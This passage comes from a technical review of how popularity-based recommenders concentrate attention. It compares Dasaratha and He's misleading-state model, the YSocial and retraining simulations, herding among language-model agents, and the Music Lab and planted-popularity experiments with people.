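Three features of a platform lower λ*, so misleading states become possible at a smaller popularity weight. The figures below come from changing one feature of the seven-story example at a time.

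- **Less reliable stories.** With stories that are true 70% of the time, λ* is about 0.93. At 60% it is 0.83, and at 55% it is 0.76.
- **More sharing.** If users share only one story each instead of three, no popularity weight produces a misleading state.
- **Longer feeds.** Going from seven stories to nine lowers λ* to about 0.70. The comparison has to be between two odd or two even numbers, because an even feed can be tied, and users then fall back on their own story.

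All three changes give other people's shares more influence relative to a user's own information. This is awkward for a platform, because long feeds and frequent sharing are also signs of high engagement.

The result holds even when users care about the truth, and it would also hold if they liked to share popular stories. But it assumes that users care about each story they share and not about the platform's long-run accuracy. Dasaratha and He suggest that users who cared about long-run accuracy might avoid misleading states.

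### Changing the feed over time

Dasaratha and He propose a remedy that doesn't require the platform to judge which stories are true. The platform starts with λ = 0, so that early users see a random selection, and switches to λ = 1 once enough evidence has accumulated. With enough early users, the chance of a misleading outcome becomes arbitrarily small, and accuracy approaches the model's maximum.

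In the seven-story example, users who follow the majority of a random feed bring true stories to about 59% of popularity. That is above the 48% they need when the platform switches to a popularity-based feed, which then lifts them to 88%. Using the feeds in the reverse order would lose this gain, because earlier shares no longer affect what users see once the feed is random, and true stories drift back towards 59% whichever side was ahead. The theorem applies to very large populations and to one question with a clear beginning. A real platform would have to recognise that a new question had come up and decide how long to wait before switching feeds.

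A platform could encourage users to rely on their own information by giving them an extra reward for sharing stories that match their own discovery. If the feed has an even number of stories and sharing a true story is worth u to the user, the reward must be at least (2q − 1)u to have any chance of removing misleading states. This minimum rises from 0.1u at q = 0.55 to 0.4u at q = 0.7, and a reward that meets it may still not be enough.

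Showing users which stories are popular does not reliably solve the problem either. In an extension of the model, each user sees a regular feed and a separate, labelled viral feed. Misleading states still arise if the viral feed is long enough. Users in this extension learn only whether a story has gone viral, so the result does not show what would happen if they saw exact share counts.

### One side can win without one story winning

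In Dasaratha and He's model, no single item takes over, because every user posts a new story. False stories can together account for most of the popularity even though each accounts for very little.

The popularity of individual stories follows a power law at the top. The fraction of stories with a score of r is proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$ when r is large, so a few stories are far more popular than the rest. The exponent for true or false stories is

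$$\gamma = 2 + \frac{a(1+\delta)}{m}, \qquad \delta = \frac{(1-\lambda)(1+C)}{\lambda}$$

where a is the probability that a new story is of that kind and m is the average number of times per period that users share stories of that kind. A smaller exponent means more very popular stories. In the misleading state at λ = 0.76, γ is 2.44 for false stories and 3.81 for true ones, so the biggest hits are overwhelmingly false.

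The exponent is always above 2, so no single story can hold a lasting monopoly. An early false story keeps collecting shares, but at an exponent of 2.44 its score grows only as the number of stories to the power 0.69, while total popularity grows in proportion to that number. Its fraction of total popularity roughly halves with every tenfold increase in the number of stories. This decline depends on new stories continuing to arrive.

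New stories also prevent one side from taking all the popularity. True stories keep arriving, and each starts with one point, so they would hold about 14% of the total in the seven-story example even if nobody ever shared them.

The two models are closer than this contrast suggests. An item in Davidson and Ye's simulation stands for a whole point of view, so its dominance is better compared with one side's dominance of the feed than with a single item's. A platform could have thousands of different clips and a very low top-item share, and still show nearly everyone the same message.

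### When dominance unites, radicalises or misleads

When a question has a correct answer, a takeover may look successful by Davidson and Ye's measures but harmful by Dasaratha and He's measures. In Davidson and Ye's vaccination example, when the item at 0.1 takes over, the strongest opponents move from −1 to about −0.10 and the strongest supporters from 1 to about 0.26. About two-fifths of the neutral population become less convinced that the vaccines are safe and effective. Dispersion and radicalisation both fall, but many users move away from a position the evidence supports.

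In these models, a dominant message brings people's opinions together if they are easily influenced, whatever the message is. It also makes their opinions more moderate if it is close to the centre, which is likely when moderate content is available and the recommender counts everyone's reactions together. Without moderate content, or with separate popularity rankings for each camp, it more often pulls people away from the centre. If the platform promotes a position, that position determines which way opinions move.

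In Dasaratha and He's model, one side normally dominates, and this is usually helpful. Whether the dominant side is right depends on how much independent information accumulates before popularity takes over. At λ = 0.76, with the same feed and users, true stories can get 85% of all popularity or only 31%, depending on what the first users happened to find.

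## Other simulations: popularity ranking, follower networks and retraining

Davidson and Ye's recommender shows one item at a time, and its items never expire. This probably makes it easier for one item to take over than on a platform where a feed holds a dozen posts and yesterday's hits drop out. Simulations that change these features still produce extreme concentration when they rank by popularity, but usually a group of items dominates, in some cases for only a day or two.

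### Popularity ranking with random reactions

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, used YSocial, a simulator of microblogging platforms such as X and Bluesky. Their main setting simulates 1,000 users, called agents, for 30 days in hourly rounds. When an agent acts, it publishes a post 30% of the time, comments on a post 50% of the time and reacts to one 20% of the time. To comment or react, it gets a feed of 12 posts and picks one at random. Comments count as posts, so they can also appear in feeds. Posts stop appearing in feeds after 36 hours.

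The agents have no tastes, and no post is better than any other. The agents differ only in their place in a fixed follower network, where the average is about 20 connections and the best-connected agent has 182. Any lasting difference in visibility must therefore come from the recommender, the network or chance.

Morini and colleagues compared six ranking rules. The first three below rank posts from the whole platform, and the others also use the follower network.

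- Newest first shows the most recent posts.
- Global popularity ranks posts by a weighted count of their reactions and comments so far. Ties go to the newest post.
- Collaborative filtering finds the 50 users whose likes overlap most with this user's likes, then recommends what most of them liked. It leaves out posts the user has already liked.
- Newest first from followed accounts fills up to 60% of the feed with posts from those accounts and the rest from the whole platform.
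- Popularity among followed accounts divides the feed in the same way but ranks both parts by popularity.
- The mixed score combines recency, followed accounts, past likes for the same creator, topic and the behaviour of similar users.

The Gini coefficients in the table include posts and creators that the recommender never showed. The last column gives the rank correlation between a post's popularity so far and the number of times the recommender shows it afterwards, averaged over the post's life. A value of 1 means that ranking posts by popularity so far gives the same order as ranking them by later exposure.

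| Ranking rule | Gini, posts | Posts shown at least once | Gini, creators | Creators shown at least once | Early popularity and later exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest first | 0.68 | 38.5% | 0.32 | 99.6% | – |
| Global popularity | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.85 | 29.2% | 1.00 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.20 | 99.4% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Newest first, followed accounts | 0.57 | 93.1% | 0.37 | 100% | 0.12 |
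| Popularity, followed accounts | 0.84 | 74.3% | 0.73 | almost 100% | 0.62 |
| Mixed score | 0.46 | 97.6% | 0.43 | 100% | 0.20 |

When posts are ranked by global popularity, fewer than 2% of them ever reach a feed. Agents pick at random from the posts they see, so their reactions contain no information about quality. A post's popularity depends only on how often the recommender showed it and on chance, and the ranking makes these chance differences last. In Davidson and Ye's model, by contrast, the winning item suits most users.

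Judging by the rules, a new post probably gets into the feeds when an old winner expires. A post needs to appear in a feed to earn its first reaction, and a post with no reactions appears only when fewer than 12 posts in circulation have any. When an old winner's place opens, it goes to whichever post is newest at that moment. If an agent picks that post, it moves ahead of every post without a reaction and can stay in the feeds for the rest of its 36 hours. If nobody picks it, newer posts push it out. This feedback is much stronger than showing posts in proportion to their popularity, since a single reaction can make the difference between constant exposure and none.

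The correlation already reaches 0.98 when posts are two hours old, mainly because about 98% of posts have no popularity and no later exposure, and so tie on both measures. It is weak evidence about how the successful posts rank against each other.

No single post can dominate in this simulation, although Morini and colleagues describe the pattern as winner-takes-all. A post can take only one of the 12 places in a feed, so it can get at most 8.3% of recommendations at any moment. Even if it kept that place in every feed for its whole life, it would get about 0.4% of the month's recommendations. A Gini coefficient of 0.99 is close to the 0.98 that would result if the 1.8% of posts that are shown all got equal exposure. The outcome is better described as about a dozen winners at a time, replaced as they expire.

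Expiry also limits how long a creator benefits from a successful post. Under global popularity, the recommender shows 29% of creators at least once in 30 days, 50% in 60 days and 67% in 90 days. If every creator had the same independent 29% chance each month, the figures would be 29%, 50% and 65%. An early lead lasts until the post expires, but it seems to give the creator almost no help with the next post.

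### Why followed accounts change the winners

Ranking posts by popularity among followed accounts, instead of across the whole platform, raises the proportion of posts shown from 1.8% to 74.3%. Under global ranking, all agents draw on the same pool and see much the same 12 posts. Limiting the ranking to followed accounts gives each agent a different pool, so a post that would fail on the platform as a whole can still rank highly among the posts of 20 or so connections.

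This favours creators with many connections. Someone with 182 followers enters 182 of these smaller contests, so their posts appear more often and get more random reactions than those of someone with ten followers. Each reaction then lifts the post in all of the followers' feeds. Compared with showing posts from followed accounts newest first, popularity ranking increases the reach of the best-connected 5% of creators by up to about 40 percentage points. Global popularity ranking gives them no such advantage, because it ignores who follows whom.

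Morini and colleagues checked this by changing the network. When connections are more evenly distributed, with 7 to 37 per agent, the best-connected group's share of recommendations falls to about a fifth of what it was in the original network. Adding more connections between friends of friends makes little difference. The advantage therefore comes mainly from a few accounts having far more followers than the rest.

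It also lasts longer than the advantage from one lucky post. Over 90 days, the Gini coefficient for creators falls from 0.85 to 0.64 under global popularity, as new winners emerge, but only from 0.73 to 0.71 under popularity among followed accounts. Ranking by popularity among followed accounts therefore looks fairer to creators after one month but is less fair after three, although it still shows many more of them at least once.

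The mixed score keeps almost everything in circulation, even though popularity helps determine which posts are scored. The recommender first collects up to 100 candidates from each of three pools, one of which contains the most popular posts on the platform. It then ranks the candidates using a score that has no term for total popularity. Morini and colleagues did not fit the weights in this score to data, and different weights could give a different result.

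### Why collaborative filtering kept posts in circulation

Collaborative filtering shows 99.4% of posts, with a Gini coefficient of just 0.20. Because likes are random, the 50 users with the most similar histories differ from one agent to the next, so agents get different recommendations. The algorithm also doesn't recommend posts an agent has already liked, and every post expires before a stable group of favourites can form.

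In the simulation, ranking by total popularity creates concentration even though the agents' likes are random, while matching users with similar histories does not. As Morini and colleagues acknowledge, this is not good evidence about collaborative filtering on real platforms. Real likes are concentrated on popular items from the start.

### Scale, feed size and post lifetime

Morini and colleagues also varied one setting at a time. Under global popularity, the number of creators who get any exposure hardly depends on the size of the platform. Their percentages work out to about 292 creators out of 1,000, 285 out of 5,000 and 281 out of 10,000. A larger platform has more posts but the same 12 places per feed, so the creators who get exposure reach a bigger audience and a larger proportion of creators get none.

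The number of creators who get exposure rises with feed size, from about 151 of 1,000 with six places per feed to 558 with 24. Even with 24 places, the recommender shows less than 5% of posts. Early popularity also predicts later exposure as well as it does with shorter feeds, since adding places doesn't change how the recommender picks posts.

When posts last longer, there are fewer winners, because each one holds its place for longer. Under global popularity, 39% of creators get exposure when posts last 24 hours, but only 25% do when posts last 48 hours. Davidson and Ye's items never expire, which is the limiting case.

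Popularity among followed accounts is the rule most sensitive to scale. The table shows what happens as the platform grows.

| Agents | Average connections | Posts shown at least once | Early popularity and later exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20 | 74% | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 99 | 37% | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 21% | 0.97 |

With 10,000 agents, this rule behaves much more like global popularity. This is partly because agents follow more accounts as the population grows, so the posts from those accounts become a large sample of the whole platform. The test can't separate the effect of more users from that of more connections. A platform where people follow 20 accounts each might keep the wider circulation however large it became.

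### How retraining became part of the simulation

YSocial's popularity rules use an explicit count. Many recommenders instead learn from past choices, and their operators retrain them as new choices come in. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates this cycle with 100 users and ten new items at each step. It compares four ordinary recommenders with a random one and with an ideal one based on what each user would enjoy.

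Chaney and colleagues ran two versions of their simulation. In one, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90. Chaney and colleagues compared the overlap between similar users' histories with the overlap under ideal recommendations. With a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When training was repeated, it rose above that level and kept rising for every recommender except the random one, but users did not enjoy their choices correspondingly more. Between random pairs of users, popularity ranking made histories more alike than any other method did.

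These results concern how similar users become, not whether one item takes over. Each user could choose an item only once, so in a run of 100 steps no item could get more than 1% of all choices. The similarity between users also doesn't determine how evenly choices are spread among items. Matrix factorisation and a recommender that matches item attributes to user profiles made users about equally similar, but matrix factorisation spread choices less evenly.

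### Retraining on purchases and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues carried this design over to real records from Amazon and Last.fm, with users who can buy or play the same thing repeatedly. Their simulation works as follows:

1. The recommender trains on the first months of real data.
2. On each simulated day, the users who were active on that day in the real data make as many choices as they really did.
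3. For each choice, the user follows the recommender with a probability called the adoption rate. If so, the user takes an item from a personal list of 20, with higher-scoring items more likely. Otherwise the user chooses independently.
4. At the end of each month, the recommender trains again on data that now include the simulated choices. The cycle runs for 24 months.

Popularity affects users' options in the simulation even when the adoption rate is zero. When users choose independently, 40% of their options are the items most popular with everyone that month, 40% are their own past favourites and 20% are items they have never tried. The results therefore measure the recommender's added effect on a population already influenced by popularity.

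*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version that used only Amazon data, uses product categories as its items. The later version seems to do the same, since its examples include coffee and electrical outlets. If coffee pulls ahead, people buy more coffee, but not necessarily from one brand, much as with stances in Davidson and Ye's model.

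#### Differences between algorithms

On the Amazon data, concentration generally rises with the adoption rate, but the size of the increase varies widely between recommendation methods. It is sharpest for SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR, which all learn hidden patterns from past choices. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.71 to 0.95, as mentioned earlier. With all three, the average overlap between users' purchase histories more than doubles between no adoption and full adoption.

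The three algorithms whose concentration rose most steeply had also recommended the smallest shares of the Amazon catalogue in a test before the simulation began. SpectralCF's recommendations covered 1.7% of it (about 25 items), DCN-V2's 4.1% and BPR's 7.5%, while those of the other five algorithms covered between 39% and 71%. Barlacchi and colleagues report these figures alongside accuracy but don't connect them to the rise in concentration. Eight algorithms are too few to establish a rule, but a platform could easily check how much of its catalogue a recommender uses before deploying it.

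ItemKNN, which recommends items that often occur together with the user's past choices, had milder effects. It sent some extra purchases to less popular items, while SpectralCF sent nearly all the extra demand to the top of the ranking. In one comparison for SpectralCF, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose 36% when the adoption rate increased from 20% to 80%. Purchases of all the other items in the comparison fell, with electrical outlets falling the most, by 86%.

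In the earlier version, the extremes were LightGCN, which spreads information through a network of users and items, and NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation. The table compares full adoption with no adoption.

| Measure | LightGCN | NeuMF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration across all purchases | Up 28% | About the same |
| Concentration within one user's purchases | Down 11% | Down 35% |
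| Overlap between users | Up 110% | Down 33% |

At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, and items from rank 21 down made no further sales. Each user gets a list of 20, so LightGCN was giving everybody essentially the same list. This concentration did not come with the best predictions, since NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven methods in Barlacchi and colleagues' initial test.

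The Last.fm data, which cover 9,254 artists, show much smaller changes. Concentration tends to be highest at intermediate adoption rates and lower when adoption is low or high. The most popular artists get more plays, but mostly from people who already listened to them. Top items can therefore increase their lead without reaching a wider audience, unlike an item that spreads to nearly all users.

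#### Individual diversity over time

In the 2026 version of their study, Barlacchi and colleagues find that individual diversity falls steadily over time with every algorithm, on both Amazon and Last.fm. This reverses their original conclusion that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more diverse, but not their conclusion that it concentrates demand overall. They had originally compared users at the end of the simulation, when those with higher adoption rates had more evenly spread purchases. The 2026 version also follows users over time at a fixed adoption rate.

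Both comparisons can be right. Users with a high adoption rate start out with more varied choices than users with a lower rate. Their choices become less varied over 24 months but are still the more varied of the two groups at the end. The original comparison showed the effect of relying more on the recommender, not the effect of staying in the loop for longer.

Their measure of diversity is also weak because it ignores how many different items a user has chosen. It is the Gini coefficient across the items the user has chosen at least once. A listener who divides 100 plays equally among five artists scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. A listener who plays one favourite 50 times and 50 other artists once each scores 0.48, despite hearing ten times as many artists. Barlacchi and colleagues noticed a case of this on Last.fm, where SpectralCF users appeared to become more diverse because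 they spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew.

Overall concentration also grows over time, but the growth slows. The simulation seems to settle with a group of favourites well ahead of the rest, and there is no sign that one would eventually take everything.

The newer work also qualifies the claim that every non-random recommender makes users more alike. In the 2025 version, NeuMF and ItemKNN both reduced the overlap between users at high adoption rates, and on Last.fm the overlap barely changed. This doesn't refute Chaney and colleagues, because they compared each recommender with an ideal one, while Barlacchi and colleagues compared theirs with no recommender. A system could make users more alike than an ideal recommender would, but less alike than they would be with none. Retraining alone does not determine the outcome, since the same monthly cycle produces a common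 list of 20 items with one algorithm and more distinct users with another.

### Populations of language-model agents

In some recent simulations, language models make the users' decisions. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 models, each in a separate population. Each agent saw the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs, selected four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. For each model, one large group chose independently. In another 16 groups of 720, agents saw how many recommendations every song had received from earlier members of their own group. Half of these groups saw the songs in random order, and the other half saw the most recommended first.

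Listing the most-recommended songs first works like a popularity recommender with no personalisation. When agents chose independently, songs got nearly the same share of recommendations in different groups. When agents could see the recommendation counts, the results differed much more between groups for all 13 models, and ordering the list by popularity increased the differences for 12 of them. In the ordered groups, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to the independent group did, for all 13 models.

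Hashemi and colleagues reran the same market eight times and got different winners. This is direct evidence of lock-in, but it doesn't show that any song took most of the recommendations. Models not designed to reason before answering were on average nearly twice as unpredictable as those that were.

A post can also spread widely without a recommender once enough agents share it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, placed 1,000 agents in a network and told each one how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. The agent then decided whether to share it, and could reconsider if more of its contacts did. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, a post reached at least half the population only if enough agents shared it at the start. The minimum ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% of agents, depending on the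 post.

This threshold resembles the barrier calculated for the softmax recommender but has a different cause. Baumann and Starnini's agents respond to their own contacts rather than to a common total, and the number of contacts matters as well as the fraction. An agent almost never shares a post when two of its ten contacts have shared it, but when 20 out of 100 have, the probability is between 20% and 94%. Each post spreads alone, so the results don't show whether one post would crowd out others.

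A network of language-model agents can have recommendations without popularity feedback. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of recommendation, one that shows a post to extra users and one that gives users new connections. Both generally increased polarisation compared with no recommendations. But a post's early lead cannot grow, because agents receive each post only once and cannot reshare it, and the recommender chooses recipients by their connections and opinions, not by the post's success.

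Language-model agents also make it harder to trace an effect to one setting. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) warns that changing one part of a prompt, such as the instruction about exploration, can unpredictably change an agent's other behaviour. Hashemi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing groups that run the same model on the same songs. Davidson and Ye vary the popularity weight by changing a number, but a researcher who varied it through prompts could not be sure that nothing else had changed.

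### How the simulations compare

The number of winners depends heavily on how many places the recommender fills. Davidson and Ye's recommender fills one place and can end with one winner. Global popularity in YSocial fills 12 and has about 12 winners at a time, and LightGCN fills a list of 20 and settles on 20 items. A shared popularity ranking makes most items lose. Personalisation prevents this only when it gives different users different items, which some of the personalised algorithms in the table fail to do.

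| Simulation | Popularity signal | Do items expire? | Personalisation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and Ye, takeover run | Share of likes over the last five steps | No | Each user's own history | One winner |
| Dasaratha and He | Total shares of each story | No, but new stories keep arriving | None | A few very popular stories, none with a lasting monopoly |
| Morini and colleagues, global popularity | Reactions and comments so far | After 36 hours | None | A few winners at a time |
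| Morini and colleagues, popularity among followed accounts | Reactions and comments so far | After 36 hours | Followed accounts | Wide circulation with 1,000 agents, much narrower with 10,000 |
| Morini and colleagues, collaborative filtering | Likes of similar users only | After 36 hours | Strong | Wide circulation |
| Chaney and colleagues, popularity ranking | All past choices | No, but each user can choose an item only once | None | Users become more alike; one winner is impossible |
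| Barlacchi and colleagues, LightGCN | Learned from past purchases | No | Almost none in practice | A few winners (20 items) |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, NeuMF | Learned from past purchases | No | Strong | Circulation about as wide as without a recommender |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, SpectralCF on Amazon | Learned from past purchases | No | Weak in practice | A few winners |
| Hashemi and colleagues, ordered list | Total recommendations, visible to agents | No | None | Winners that differ from run to run |
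| Baumann and Starnini | Number of contacts who have shared | No | Each agent's contacts | One post at a time, which either spreads widely or stays small |

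## Experiments with people: parallel markets and planted popularity

In the simulations above, researchers wrote the rules that users followed or had a language model make the users' choices. Experiments with people can test whether a real audience sustains an early lead. They also let researchers run the same market several times from the same starting point, which is necessary to test for lock-in.

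### The Music Lab

The best-known of these experiments is the Music Lab, a website that Salganik, Dodds and Watts described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Its 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States, chose from a menu of 48 songs by bands they almost certainly didn't know. They clicked on a title to hear the song, rated it from one to five stars, decided whether to download it for free, and went back to the menu.

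The site ran two experiments, one after the other, between October 2004 and March 2005. In each, it randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and no information passed between worlds.

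In Experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In Experiment 2, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. This column acts as a popularity recommender, like the ordered list that Hashemi and colleagues gave their language-model agents.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of downloads. To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's share in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences:

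$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}}\sum_{j<k}|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is song i's share of downloads in world j, and W is the number of worlds. Eight worlds give 28 pairs. If a song gets 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair contributes four percentage points. The unpredictability of a condition is the average of $u_i$ over all 48 songs. Each experiment had only one independent group, so Salganik and colleagues split it randomly into halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

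The table gives the approximate results, using the values from Borghesi and Bouchaud's *Of Songs and Men*, a later analysis of the experiment.

| What participants saw | Gini coefficient | Average difference in a song's share between two worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No counts, random order | 0.22 | 0.45 percentage points |
| Counts, random order | 0.35 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Counts, most downloaded first | 0.5 | 1.3 percentage points |

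The average song had 2.1% of downloads, so a typical difference of 1.3 points is large. Some of that difference is sampling noise. Two groups of this size would differ by about 0.45 points, the figure in the first row, even if nobody influenced anybody.

The effect on inequality is very consistent, with all eight worlds in each experiment more unequal than the independent group. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports Gini coefficients from 0.28 to 0.42 in Experiment 1 and from 0.45 to 0.56 in Experiment 2, so the ranges don't overlap. The evidence on unpredictability is slightly weaker. Visible counts clearly increased it within each experiment, but the further increase from Experiment 1 to Experiment 2 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

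Because the site assigned people at random, the difference between the worlds and the independent group must come from what participants saw. The two experiments are harder to compare with each other, because the menu changed from a grid to a column and the proportion of women rose from 36% to 74%. The proportion rose because the researchers recruited from different parts of the same teen website.

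### What quality decided

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, so "quality" here means only what this audience chose without knowing what others had chosen. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The popularity of "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, varied widely. In Experiment 2 it finished in the bottom half of the chart in six worlds and in the top half in the other two. These worlds had the same kind of audience, so the difference came from chance and social influence. Salganik and Watts later ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international, and the song came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. This later success was probably due more to different tastes, because the new participants were also more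 likely to download the song after hearing it.

Salganik and Watts also calculated how much a record executive could have learned from testing the songs on the independent group. If the executive guessed that every song in an Experiment 2 world would get an equal share, the errors over all 48 songs would add up to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 2. Knowing each song's share in the independent group would reduce the total to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%.

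Averaging results across many worlds makes quality much easier to see. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds of Experiment 1 correlated at 0.93 with their average ranks in Experiment 2. A real platform can't do this averaging because it has only one history.

The third experiment suggests that more exploration makes a market more predictable. Its participants listened to an average of 7.2 songs each in the social influence worlds, compared with 3.5 in Experiment 2. Inequality was about the same, but unpredictability was lower. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed when people listened to so many. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiment had only two worlds and a different audience.

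### No song took everything

If one of the 48 songs had received every download, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.98. The highest value in any world of Experiments 1 and 2 was 0.56. When one song has a share s of downloads, the Gini coefficient is at least s − 1/48, so even in that world the top song can't have had more than 58% of downloads.

The top song's real share of downloads was probably far smaller. In Experiment 2, participants had almost a 50% chance of playing the song at the top when they arrived, compared with about 5% for a song in the middle. But they played 3.5 songs each on average, so the top song received only about one listen in seven. Its share of downloads would have been similar, unless people were much more likely to download it than the other songs they played. The Music Lab is therefore good evidence for unequal and unpredictable success, but not for winner-take-all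 virality.

Inequality levelled off before the experiments ended. In one world, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, which made the shares nearly equal, but the final Gini coefficient was still 0.33, in line with the other worlds of Experiment 1. This stability counts against feedback with an exponent far above 1, which should have kept increasing the leader's share. An exponent slightly above 1 would be hard to detect with so little data.

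Each world in Experiment 2 had only about 2,500 listens and 1,000 downloads, and the median participant played one song. The takeover in Davidson and Ye's example run begins only after about 400,000 recommendations, so an experiment the size of the Music Lab couldn't have shown a takeover that late.

### A fitted threshold

Borghesi and Bouchaud adapted a model of magnets to the Music Lab data to estimate how strongly participants imitated each other. In their model, person i chooses song a if

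$$F_a + h_{i,a} + J\,(M\varphi_a - 1) > 0$$

F is the song's appeal to everyone, h is this person's own taste, φ is the song's current share of all choices, M is the number of songs and J is the strength of imitation. A song with an average share gets no bonus from imitation, while a song with five times the average share gets a bonus of 4J.

Borghesi and Bouchaud estimate J at about 0.17 when the songs were in random order and 0.30 when the most downloaded songs came first. With their other fitted values, a person chooses a song of average appeal and average popularity about 8% of the time. If the song is five times as popular, the probability rises to about 17% at J = 0.17 and 29% at J = 0.30.

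Borghesi and Bouchaud put the model's critical value of J at about 0.29 for these data. With a very large audience, all worlds would end up with the same shares if J were below that value, while above it their shares would differ no matter how many people took part. On these figures, Experiment 2 was just above the point where early chance starts to have permanent effects, and a slightly less prominent chart could have kept it below.

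There are several reasons not to rely on this. Borghesi and Bouchaud matched the model to a few summary figures. They note that other settings fit the independent group equally well, and the critical value depends on those settings. They also give no margin of error, which is needed to interpret a difference of 0.01. With 700 people per world, chance produces sizeable differences on both sides of the threshold, so the experiment can't show a sharp change there.

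The model also treats listening and downloading as one decision, and it predicts that total consumption rises as imitation gets stronger, which didn't happen in the experiment. The fit does show that imitation was strong enough to distort the ranking of songs, but it is poor evidence that the market was close to a tipping point.

The threshold also differs from the onset of monopoly. Crossing it makes the winner depend on history, but the fitted model's Gini coefficient is only about 0.5 at that point.

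### Planted popularity

The parallel worlds show that early differences can last, but those differences arose on their own, so a song that got ahead early may have had some advantage that the researchers didn't measure. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts removed this doubt by planting the differences. In a market with 12,207 participants, they inverted the songs' true popularity, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular.

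Participants downloaded most songs with a falsely high download count often enough to keep them ahead, while songs with a falsely low count stayed behind. This is direct causal evidence of lock-in, at least for the length of the experiment, because the researchers had chosen which songs would lead.

The very best songs were an exception and recovered their popularity in the long run. Overall, the inversion weakened the relationship between a song's appeal and its popularity. Participants also downloaded fewer songs in total, most likely because the false counts led them to use their few listens on songs they liked less.

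The trial-offer model helps explain why only the best songs came back. Suppose the site shows 100 downloads for a poor song and 10 for a good one, people try songs in proportion to those counts, and chance plays no part. If 50% of those who try the good song download it, and 25% of those who try the poor one do, the good song catches up when each has 1,000 downloads. If the rates are 40% and 30%, it doesn't catch up until each has 100,000. A moderately better song could therefore be catching up and still seem permanently behind when the experiment ends.

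Recovery also depends on people who ignore the chart. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (*American Journal of Sociology*) describes how recovery can build up. Many people follow the majority, but a substantial number choose the better option anyway. Their choices make that option look more popular, which persuades others to choose it too. A recommender that shows only the leader would stop this process, since nobody could choose the alternative.

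### Position on the page and visible counts

The Music Lab's second experiment put popular songs at the top and displayed their download counts, so it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of seeing the counts. This matters for recommenders, which often control position without showing counts.

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, used lists of 100 science stories to separate the effect of visible votes from the effects of appeal and position. They first showed people the stories in random order, without vote counts, to estimate each story's appeal and how much attention each position received. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. They then showed other people the number of earlier votes and compared the results with what appeal and position alone would predict. The visible votes affected a story's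 popularity about half as much as its position or its content did.

It is less clear whether popularity changes what people like or only what they try. In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, people who opened a story in full voted for it 50% of the time when votes were hidden and 66% of the time when they were visible. Hogg and Lerman conclude that seeing the votes changed preferences. But people also opened fewer stories when they could see the votes, and may have picked the ones they were already more likely to enjoy.

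Two other analyses suggest that popularity mainly affects what people try. According to MIT News, researchers who reanalysed the Music Lab found that popularity affected whether people played a song, but the percentage of a song's listeners who downloaded it was consistent across versions of the site. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, likewise found no sign that a story's position or displayed popularity changed how likely its readers were to recommend it.

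If that is right, the Music Lab results apply to recommenders more easily than they first appear to. A recommender determines what people try, so popularity feedback doesn't require people to want to follow the crowd.

Abeliuk and colleagues also tested whether a different ranking rule would reduce the feedback. They gave 1,621 people a list of ten science stories. Each person read one and could recommend it. The site ranked the stories either by popularity, measured as total recommendations, or by quality, measured as recommendations per reading. Under each rule, some participants also saw bars showing how popular each story was. Each of the four combinations of ranking rule and display ran in four separate worlds.

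| Ranking | Popularity bars | Top story's average share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popularity | Shown | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality | Shown | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality | Hidden | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | Hidden | 19% | 0.35 |

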